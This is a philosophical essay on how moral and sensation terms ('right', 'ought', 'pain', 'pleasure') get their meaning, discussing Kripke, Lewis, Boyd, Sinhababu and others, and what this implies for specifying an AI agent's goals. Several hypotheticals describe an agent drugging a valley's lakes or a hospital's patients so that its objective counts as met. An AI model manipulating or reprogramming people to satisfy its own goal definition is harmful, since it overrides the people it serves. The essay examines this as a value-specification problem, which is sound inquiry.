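Readers of *Morality as Fixed Computation* tested this by supposing that somebody reprograms all of humanity to enjoy murdering and being murdered. An AI that had recorded people's values beforehand might change everyone back, while one that kept updating its record might create more people so that there could be more murders. One reader wanted everyone changed back and said he would not take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. Another asked whether a time traveller from 1800 should have refused to listen to modern arguments against slavery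 on the same grounds.

The cases differ if reprogramming bypasses people's judgement and arguments against slavery appeal to it. A process that starts from the values of 1800 could then lead to the conclusion that slavery is wrong, while ignoring the effects of reprogramming. But the people of 1800 supply the standards for a good argument, so if they wrongly dismissed certain kinds of argument, or the testimony of certain people, the process might repeat the mistake. Yudkowsky allows moral arguments to change even what people count as a moral argument, though he holds that all of this grows out of a particular starting point.

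The philosopher Toby Ord asked what happens to the meaning of "should" when a person's preferences change. The person might have meant something different before, or might have been mistaken at one of the two times. On Arbital's account, if the change came from considering a good argument, the function was the same throughout and the person has corrected an error. If it came from a pill, the person now follows a different function. An agent that updates its goal whenever people change their minds has to distinguish these cases, but advertising and propaganda often fall between them.

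### When reflection does not converge

Reflection might not lead everyone to the same values. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. If a value is something disposed to produce a certain response in us, it is unclear whether things that would produce that response in only some of us count as values. Even one person might end up with different values depending on which arguments they heard first.

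Suppose the Greeks would come to want peace if they heard the arguments in one order but would still want battles if they heard them in another. The scores and averages are the same as when the machine was unsure, with battles averaging 0.55 and peace 0.6. But now there is no single answer to discover, so further study gains nothing. If the machine could also organise athletic contests that score 0.7 on either set of values, it should choose those. A machine that was merely uncertain would do better to investigate, since it could then expect 0.85.

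A designer who applied Lewis's rule for ties would have to conclude that "right" names nothing here. That would be a strange reason to stop caring about the Greeks. One critic of Yudkowsky replies that any adequate account must do at least as well as a person's current preferences. Another response is relativism, on which an act can be right by one person's standards and wrong by another's. Arbital's theory is relative in this sense because it defines "right" for one person at one time. It could still give everyone the same answer if people's values converged. If they don't, an agent that serves a whole valley needs a rule for combining them, and the residents may disagree about that rule too.

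### Moral functionalism

Jackson and the philosopher Philip Pettit tie "right" to people's beliefs about morality instead of their desires. Arbital lists their theory, moral functionalism, among the closest relatives of its own. Moral functionalism defines moral terms by the Ramsey–Lewis method, using the shared beliefs of ordinary people as the theory. Some of these beliefs are about kinds of act, such as that breaking a promise is usually wrong. Others connect moral terms, such as that a right gives others a duty to respect it. Others are about motivation, such as that people who judge an act right are normally inclined to do it. Rightness is then whatever property best fits the role of "right" in all these beliefs taken together.

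Moral functionalism relies on the theory people would hold after they finished criticising and debating their present one. So it also specifies a process, and it also has a problem if the debate could end in more than one way.

An agent that uses this definition has to hold fixed both the original residents' moral theory and the referent of "right". If it consulted whatever moral theory people share in the outcome, gathering gravel might well be right according to the drugged residents' theory. Keeping the original theory may not be enough, because after the drug, gathering gravel fits that theory's beliefs about motivation, while helping neighbours fits the rest. If the beliefs about motivation carry 2 points out of 9 and the others carry 7, helping neighbours is still right. With those weights reversed, gathering gravel would be right, and the agent would use the drug unless it also kept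 the original referent.

### Moral Twin Earth

Other philosophers have tried to treat moral terms like "water", in response to G. E. Moore. He argued in 1903 that nobody can define "good", because for any proposed definition, such as "what we desire to desire", people can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord, 1997) explains why many philosophers no longer think this shows that goodness isn't a natural property. People could also sensibly ask whether H2O was water, even though water is H2O. Perhaps "good" likewise refers to a natural property that people have yet to identify.

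Richard Boyd's causal theory offers an account of how a value term could be tied to what people want. In Hambly's summary, a term refers to a property if people's dealings with that property tend to make the beliefs they express using the term truer of it. Boyd suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, including love, friendship, health and control over one's own life.

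Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a version of Putnam's thought experiment. The people of Moral Twin Earth speak a language that sounds exactly like English. They use "right" to recommend actions and settle what to do, and they feel guilty when they do what they call "wrong". But the property that regulates our use of "right" belongs to a consequentialist theory, on which only the results of an act matter, while the one that regulates theirs belongs to a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results.

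Suppose we say a lie was right because it spared many people pain, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it wasn't right. On Boyd's theory, we and the visitor are talking about different properties, so both statements can be true, as when an Earthling and a Twin Earthling each call their own liquid "water". Horgan and Timmons think we and the visitor obviously disagree. If so, the meaning of "right" depends more on how the word guides action than on the property that has regulated its use.

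The objection also applies to the rigid dispositional form. If the visitor's people would value different things after ideal reflection, their "right" refers to something different from ours. Chappell makes essentially this objection when he says that Yudkowsky's view leaves no room for fundamental disagreement. Arbital accepts a similar result for an imagined machine that cares only about making paperclips. The machine doesn't disagree with us about what is right, since it just does whatever leads to the most paperclips. That is easier to accept than the result for the visitor, who argues, apologises and feels guilt much as we do.

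Sayre-McCord replies that moral terms refer to moral kinds, not natural kinds. Whether two acts are of the same moral kind is a question for moral theory, just as whether two samples are the same liquid is a question for science. Different natural properties could therefore regulate our word and the visitor's while both words pick out one moral kind. In terms of the jade example, he changes the sortal to "same moral kind". This preserves the disagreement, but an agent using that sortal would need a good deal of moral theory before it could tell what its examples of right acts had in common.

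Some philosophers accept that the words differ in meaning but still explain the disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that we and the visitor may be disagreeing about which concepts to use, while Merli suggests that we may have conflicting attitudes. Janice Dowell instead questions the evidence, arguing that competence in English requires only the ability to coordinate, communicate and gather information with its words. Competent speakers may therefore have no special insight into whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as theirs.

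### One person on two planets

Hambly's version of the argument avoids these replies because it involves only one person. It builds on a case by Paul Boghossian in which a man, Peter, is unknowingly moved from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth and lives there long enough to acquire the local concept of water. Peter looks at a lake there, remembers one on Earth, and concludes that both contain water. If his two thoughts involve different concepts, he has made a logical mistake that he can't detect by reflecting on his thoughts.

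Hambly adapts the example about the liquid to "ought". Simon moves between Earth and a planet where a different property regulates the use of the word. He thinks that James, whom he met on the new planet, did what he ought to do. He also remembers that John did what he ought to do on Earth, and concludes that each man has done what he ought to do at least once. On a causal theory, "ought" changes its meaning between Simon's two premises, so his conclusion doesn't follow. Hambly finds it highly plausible that Simon's reasoning is valid, which counts against the causal theory whether or not Simon disagrees with anybody.

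Someone might object that Simon, unlike Peter, would notice the difference, because people around him would apply "ought" to unfamiliar acts. Hambly answers that people on Earth also apply the word differently from one another and don't usually conclude that they have different concepts. Simon might instead adopt some of his new neighbours' opinions.

A causal theorist can also appeal to reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. If one highly eligible property lies close to both planets' use of "ought", the word may refer to that property on both planets, in which case Simon's reasoning is sound. Lewis held that a property is more eligible the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental physics. Hambly agrees with critics who find it incredible that what we ought to do could depend on the length of a definition in microphysics.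 Dunaway and McPherson instead count as eligible the properties that credible theoretical disciplines recognise.

An agent that learned "right" from several communities would be in Simon's position. Suppose it has records of 40 acts called right in one town and 30 in another, and different properties have regulated the two towns' use of the word. If Boyd's theory is correct, the total of 70 mixes two quantities, and the agent should find out which town its engineers learned the word from before it tries to increase either. If Hambly is correct that "ought" keeps its meaning, and "right" does too, the total measures a single quantity, and the agent should seriously consider that one of the towns may have been wrong about some of its acts.

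## Pain and pleasure: terms whose role and referent may coincide

Hattiangadi and Chappell suggest that "ought" is super-rigid, and "pain" is a better-known candidate. Many philosophers think that anything that feels like pain is pain, so the word "pain" and the description people use to identify pain can't refer to different things. If so, an agent told to reduce pain would not have to choose between keeping the term's role and keeping its referent.

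### Heat and pain

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke compares the claim that heat is molecular motion with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. He admits he knows virtually nothing about C-fibres, but his argument would work with any brain state.

People identify heat by a sensation it causes, but heat could exist without causing it. Molecules could move with nobody there to feel them, and some creatures might get the sensation from something else. Someone who thinks that heat could have turned out not to be molecular motion is imagining a case where something else causes the sensation. This explains why "heat is molecular motion" seems as though it could have been false, even though it is necessarily true.

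Kripke argues that this explanation fails for pain. A person can have the sensation of heat when there is no heat, but a person who has the sensation of pain is in pain. We identify pain by how it feels, and how it feels is essential to it.

Kripke also imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to create moving molecules. Making creatures that feel the motion as heat is a further task. To create C-fibre firing, God only has to create creatures with the right fibres and stimulate them. But God apparently still has to make the creatures feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle or nothing at all. If that is a further task, C-fibre firing could exist without pain, and the two are not identical. Kripke thinks this is a strong argument against the usual forms of materialism, though he grants that it doesn't rule out a reply.

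Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, restates the point in terms of intensions. "Mass" arguably has two different intensions. The primary one picks out whatever property resists acceleration and attracts other bodies in the right way, and the secondary one picks out the property that actually does so. A different property could fill that role in another world, much as XYZ fills the role of water. But it isn't clear that "pseudoconsciousness", something that feels like consciousness without being consciousness, makes sense. Chalmers therefore thinks the two intensions of words for experiences plausibly coincide.

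### What the agent gains

Suppose a hospital builds an agent to reduce its patients' pain, and Kripke and Chalmers are right about how "pain" works. The agent's score for an outcome *w* then depends only on how much of the feeling of pain *w* contains, not on which world *a* is actual.

The agent can still be uncertain about which nerve fibres accompany pain. Suppose 100 patients are in pain, and the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the accompanying fibres are C-fibres and a 0.3 probability that they are D-fibres. It can silence only one type. Silencing the C-fibres relieves an expected 70 patients, while testing first lets it relieve all 100, so the test adds an expected 30. This is ordinary uncertainty about what an action will lead to, unlike the valley agent's uncertainty about how much it valued a lake of H2O.

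The valley's refill problem also has no equivalent here. No factory could supply something that feels exactly like pain and isn't pain.

These advantages depend on the agent having the right concept. Schroer points out in *Do the primary and secondary intensions of phenomenal concepts coincide* that Chalmers makes his claim only about "pure" concepts, which characterise an experience by its own nature. "The feeling that injuries typically cause" is not a pure concept, since it would pick out a tickle in a world where injuries tickled. An agent that has never been in pain may have only impure concepts of it. If the hospital could rewire its patients so that injuries tickled and music hurt, an agent that kept the role as the meaning of "pain" would prevent the tickles and let the music play. To avoid this, it would have to keep the referent, or borrow the engineers' concept through what Cappelen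 and Dever call metasemantic deference.

### Whether "pain" names a feeling

People also say that they have a pain in a foot or a tooth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to attribute something bad to a part of the body, which one could plausibly identify with tissue damage. Used this way, the word "pain" no longer supports Kripke's premise, because an amputee can feel an ache in a foot that isn't there.

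*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* objects that Kripke uses "heat" for something outside the observer but "pain" for the experience itself. A like-for-like comparison would pair molecular motion with tissue damage, and the sensation of heat with the sensation of pain. The contrast between heat and pain then disappears, but a contrast remains between sensations and their causes, and Kripke could restate his argument for all sensations. The hospital still has to tell its agent whether "pain" means the sensation or the tissue damage, because an agent that reduced tissue damage would treat a painless wound and ignore an amputee's phantom pain.

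Even for sensations, it is a strong claim that there can't be an itch nobody feels, or that a pain has every feature it is felt to have. *Everyday Thinking About Bodily Sensations* suggests that people accept such claims because they think of a sensation as nothing more than how it feels. This would explain the belief, but it doesn't show that sensations are really like that.

### The madman and the Martian

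Lewis, who defined a mental state as the occupant of a causal role, tested his definition on two imaginary characters in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). The madman is human and has the brain state that people have when they are in pain, but in him it is caused by exercise on an empty stomach. The state turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. The Martian dislikes injury, groans when hurt and tries to escape, just as we do, but he has no C-fibres. Instead, small cavities in his feet inflate with fluid when someone pinches him.

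Lewis thought a credible theory should allow that both the madman and the Martian are in pain. *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) explains that simple theories can't allow this. Functionalism, on which being in pain is being in a state that fills the pain role, excludes the madman, and the identity theory, on which pain is whatever state fills that role in us, excludes the Martian.

Lewis's solution is to say that someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills the role of pain in the appropriate population. He names four things that make a population appropriate:

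- It is ours, since "pain" is our word.
- The individual belongs to it.
- The individual is not exceptional in it.
- It is a natural kind, such as a species.

For the Martian, the Martian population fails only the condition of being ours, and for the madman, humanity fails only the condition that he not be exceptional in it. A mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate for odd reasons and with odd effects, is a harder case because the Martian population fails both conditions. Lewis was inclined to count him as in pain too.

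| Policy | Ordinary human | Madman | Martian | Mad Martian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the role (a state that works like pain in this individual) | pain | no pain | pain | no pain |
| Keeping the referent (C-fibre firing) | pain | pain | no pain | no pain |
| Lewis's rule | pain | pain | pain | pain |
| Kripke's view | if it hurts | if it hurts | if it hurts | if it hurts |

Suppose the hospital has 10 ordinary humans with their C-fibres firing, 5 madmen in the same state and 12 Martians with inflated feet. The agent can either silence the C-fibres or deflate the feet. If it keeps the role, deflating the feet counts as relieving 12 patients and silencing the C-fibres counts as relieving 10, so it deflates the feet. If it keeps the referent, the totals are 0 and 15, and under Lewis's rule they are 12 and 15, so in both cases it silences the C-fibres. On Kripke's view, it would have to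 find out who is hurting, and it could not be certain of that from the facts mentioned so far.

### Problems with the population rule

Lewis's conditions can conflict. Suppose humans belonged to a larger group of species in most of which C-fibre firing causes finger-snapping. The madman would be exceptional among humans but typical of the larger group. Both populations include him and both are natural kinds, so the rule counts him as in pain only if the condition that the population be ours outweighs the condition that he be unexceptional in it. Lewis described a case with no clear answer, in which the state that is pain for most of us works as thirst in a small subpopulation. We might be unable to decide whether its members were in pain or thirsty, and the agent would have to choose between bringing them painkillers and bringing them water.

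The agent can also exploit the rule. Lewis denied that "pain" is a rigid designator, so in each world the word applies to whatever state fills the role there. Suppose a drug turns ordinary people into madmen, whose C-fibres still fire, but the firing only makes them think about mathematics and snap their fingers. If the agent drugs one patient, he is still in pain under the rule, because the state still fills the role in other humans. If it drugs everybody, the state no longer fills the role in any human population, so under the rule nobody is in pain.

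*Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* mentions a stipulation that would prevent this, under which "pain in humans" denotes, in every world, the state that plays the pain role in humans in our world. But the stipulation covers only pain in humans, so the agent would need a similar entry for Martians and every other species, and it would have no entry for a species that doesn't exist yet.

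In the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis answers the objection that his theory describes how pain works but leaves out how it feels. He argues that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. Lewis and Kripke therefore agree that whatever feels like pain is pain. But Kripke thinks the feeling determines which states are pains, while Lewis thinks the facts about roles and populations determine which states feel painful. So this shared premise doesn't by itself remove the choice between role and referent.

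Lewis's view implausibly implies that the first patient stops feeling pain when the agent gives the drug to the last few people, although nothing in his body has changed. Kripke objects more generally to treating it as contingent that a state is a pain. He finds it absurd that the very pain he now has could have existed without being a mental state at all.

People with pain asymbolia, a neuropsychiatric condition, partly resemble the madman. They report feeling pain but lack the emotional reactions and avoidance that usually accompany it. Either they feel the quality that makes something a pain without its unpleasantness, or unpleasantness is part of that quality and they are wrong to call what they feel pain. The principle that whatever feels like pain is pain doesn't settle which is true, and a hospital presumably cares about the unpleasantness.

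### Concepts that point at brain states

Many physicalists accept that nobody could work out what pain feels like from a description of the brain, but deny that this makes pain something beyond the brain. They attribute the gap to how people think about experience. In Brian Loar's version, as Schroer interprets it, a concept of an experience works like pointing inwards and represents a property simply as "that property again". Since the concept contains no description, nothing in neuroscience could entail that it applies, even if the property is a brain state.

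David Papineau defends a view of this type against Chalmers, and so do Carruthers and Veillet in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. Chalmers presents a dilemma about the feature of our concepts that is supposed to explain the gap. If physics can explain the feature, then zombies, imagined physical duplicates of us without experience, have it too. But zombies seem to lack our knowledge of experience, so the feature wouldn't explain that knowledge. If physics can't explain the feature, the physicalist has left something unexplained. A physicalist can answer that zombies have concepts and beliefs matching ours, and that some of ours refer to experiences because we have those experiences.

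If Loar is right, the hospital's agent needs to know which property people's concept of pain refers to. Whenever humans are in pain, their C-fibres are firing and they are in a state that plays the role of pain. The thought "that again" fits both properties equally well. If the concept refers to the firing, the Martian is not in pain, and if it refers to being in a state with that role, he is. This is the qua problem again, because attending more closely to the pain won't settle which property the concept refers to.

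Loar's concept also seems too thin, because we apparently learn more about an experience through introspection than "that again". Schroer proposes that introspection reveals some of the experience's make-up. An experience of orange, for example, contains equal amounts of a reddish element and a yellowish one, and the concept points to each. What the concept picks out then depends on what those elements actually are, so its two intensions can differ.

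Schroer also argues for this from something Chalmers seems to accept. Chalmers leaves open whether experiences are basic features of the world or derive from more basic "protophenomenal" features, as temperature derives from simpler physical properties. Schroer thinks introspection can't settle which is true. If experiences are basic, they have no parts, and if they derive from something else, they contain it. So the primary intension of "pain" picks out a simple property if experiences turn out to be basic and a complex one if they turn out to be derived, whereas its secondary intension always picks out whichever property is actual.

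Chalmers has suggested in reply that introspection could reveal the nature of an experience without revealing what underlies it, just as someone can understand what fragility is without knowing what makes a particular glass fragile. Schroer answers that Chalmers would need to explain how an experience can depend on underlying features while remaining distinct from them, and that popular accounts of this relation don't fit the case.

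If Schroer is right that our pains are complex, an agent that kept the referent of "pain" would ignore creatures that had a simple property instead, even if it felt exactly the same to them. Hardly anyone would want that. People disagree about whether XYZ would be an acceptable substitute for water, but a creature that hurts as we do surely matters whatever its pain is made of. The case for keeping the role is therefore much stronger for pain than for water, provided the role is defined by how the state feels rather than by what it causes.

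David Braddon-Mitchell, John Hawthorne and Robert Stalnaker have each proposed another way for the intensions to differ. In Chalmers's summary, "consciousness" refers to a nonphysical property if the actual world contains one of the right sort, and otherwise to a physical property. On the same account of "pain", an outcome with 100 purely physical creatures that behave as though they were in agony contains no pain if our own pains are nonphysical, and 100 creatures in pain if ours are physical. An agent that knew everything about the outcome would still need to know whether our pains are physical before it could score it.

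### If nothing has the felt quality

Illusionists think that experiences only seem to have felt qualities. Keith Frankish, who introduced the name in 2016, holds that the task is to explain why people are so convinced that their experiences have these qualities. An agent that accepted illusionism but required pain by definition to have a felt quality would conclude, like an error theorist, that there is no pain, and would leave groaning patients untreated.

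François Kammerer's *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019) describes the difficulty. Some situations seem good or bad because of the experiences in them. If illusionists accept this link between felt quality and value, they may have to revise their ethics drastically, because they hold that nothing has the quality that was supposed to matter. If they reject the link, they need to justify rejecting something so intuitive.

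*Ethics Without Sentience* (Kammerer, 2022) extends the problem to materialists in general. Some are illusionists, who deny that felt qualities exist, so on their view these qualities can't matter. Others think that felt qualities exist and are physical. But people think these qualities matter because of how introspection presents them, and many materialists hold that introspection is misleading about what they are. Kammerer concludes that, if materialism is true, felt experience is probably not especially important morally, and that ethics should stop relying on it. Leonard Dung defended its importance, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024).

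Defenders of illusionism can answer that they accept that people are conscious and that consciousness matters, but give a different account of what it is. On their account, a patient in agony has a state that commands attention, crowds out other thoughts and produces a desperate wish for it to stop, and it is reasonable to care about that. This seems right about the patient, but it removes the special status of "pain". The agent would be looking for a state that does certain things, and it would again have to decide whether the Martian's inflated feet qualify and whether the madman's firing fibres do.

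### From introspection to hedonism

If experience shows people what pain and pleasure are, it may also show them that pain is bad and pleasure is good. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, uses this idea to defend hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good and displeasure the only evil. He argues as follows:

1. People disagree widely about morality. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending.
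2. At least one side in each disagreement is wrong, so most of the ways in which people form moral beliefs are unreliable.
3. People should therefore keep only those moral beliefs that come from a reliable process.
4. Phenomenal introspection, which is attending to what one's experience is like, is reliable. It shows that an experience of lemon yellow is bright, and in the same way it shows that an experience of pleasure is good.
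5. No other reliable process supports a moral belief unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already reliable. So people should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from it, and give up the rest.

Sinhababu writes that he sometimes doubts that pleasure is good, then eats or drinks something pleasant and is convinced again.

Step 4 is the weak point. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu measures a process's reliability by the share of its beliefs that are true. If 954 out of 1,000 are true, a further belief from the same process has a 95.4% chance of being true, other things being equal. He compares the step from brightness to goodness with Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons through a telescope that had proved reliable on Earth. But the dispute is over whether goodness can be introspected at all, and there was no similar doubt that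 moons can be seen. A record of correct beliefs about brightness is weak evidence that goodness can be introspected.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that introspection doesn't help anyone who thinks that the value of pleasure is a further property, over and above pleasure. Such a person may be directly acquainted with pleasure, but that doesn't acquaint them with its value. Sinhababu avoids this objection by identifying goodness with pleasure, as chemists identify water with H2O. But he accepts that if X and Y are identical in this way, someone can know that X is present without being in a position to know that Y is. People had plenty of contact with H2O before anyone knew that it was water. So contact with pleasure doesn't guarantee knowledge of goodness, and Sinhababu appeals to introspection itself and to other philosophers who report the same result.

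The comparison with water also means that "good" might have turned out to refer to something else, so its primary and secondary intensions could differ even if those of "pleasure" don't. Another argument in Sinhababu's essay would make the two intensions of "good" coincide. Sinhababu defines a good event as one that should please every possible being with moral feelings, and holds that a feeling should occur when it is accurate. What pleases people varies, so a pleasure can be accurate for everyone only if it represents something by resembling it, as a quotation does by repeating the same words. Pleasure then accurately represents only pleasure. If this is right, "good" picks out pleasure in every possible world. Much depends on the claim that pleasure represents something, which is open to doubt in cases like the pleasure of a warm bath.

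An agent that accepted hedonism would not need to ask whether "good" refers to what the valley's residents value now or to what they would value after a change. It could still put the drug in the lakes, because under hedonism the drug would be an improvement if the residents would then enjoy gravel more than they now enjoy clean lakes and good schools. Sinhababu agrees that hedonism is counterintuitive, but thinks our intuitions are too unreliable to count against it.

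### Mistakes about experience

Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are often wrong about their own current experience. For instance, many believe they see a wide area in clear detail. If they stare straight ahead and slowly move a playing card in from the side, they are surprised by how close to the centre it has to be before they can identify it.

Sinhababu replies that people usually make such mistakes by reasoning about what their experience is likely to be, not by attending to it. He adds that even Schwitzgebel concedes that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. That concession is less help with mild discomfort or faint contentment, which might make up most of the total when an agent adds up pleasures and pains over a whole population.

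Schwitzgebel's examples don't refute Kripke's claim that a feeling of pain is always a pain, because a person can still misjudge what they feel. Suppose a blindfolded man expects a hot iron and cries out when somebody touches him with ice. He may have briefly felt pain, or he may have felt cold and judged that it was pain. The hospital's agent has only his cry and his report to go on, so it may not be able to tell which.

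### Pleasure as an attitude

Sinhababu's kind of hedonism requires a feeling that pleasures share. Fred Feldman writes that pleasures "have just about nothing in common phenomenologically", and takes pleasure to be fundamentally an attitude. In Chris Heathwood's version, a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake.

Sinhababu answers that the shared quality is feeling good. This quality is thin, and other qualities usually accompany it, just as brightness always comes with some colour. If careful introspection found several fundamentally different ways of feeling good, he would suggest a hedonism with several kinds of goodness. Even if Feldman is right about the nature of pleasure, Sinhababu thinks experiences still have a pleasant or unpleasant tone that introspection can detect.

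But if Heathwood is right, many different sensations could fill the role that "pleasure" describes, and we again face the choice between role and referent that Kripke's argument seemed to remove. Suppose the valley's residents like the sensations of swimming and dislike those of damp clothes. The agent has a drug that would reverse these likings, and damp clothes are easier to provide than swimming. An agent that kept the referent would still count swimming as pleasure and would make the drugged residents swim after they had come to hate it. That seems wrong, since somebody who likes a sensation is enjoying it, whatever people liked before. An agent that kept the role would avoid this mistake, but it would have the same reason to use the drug as it had in the gravel case.
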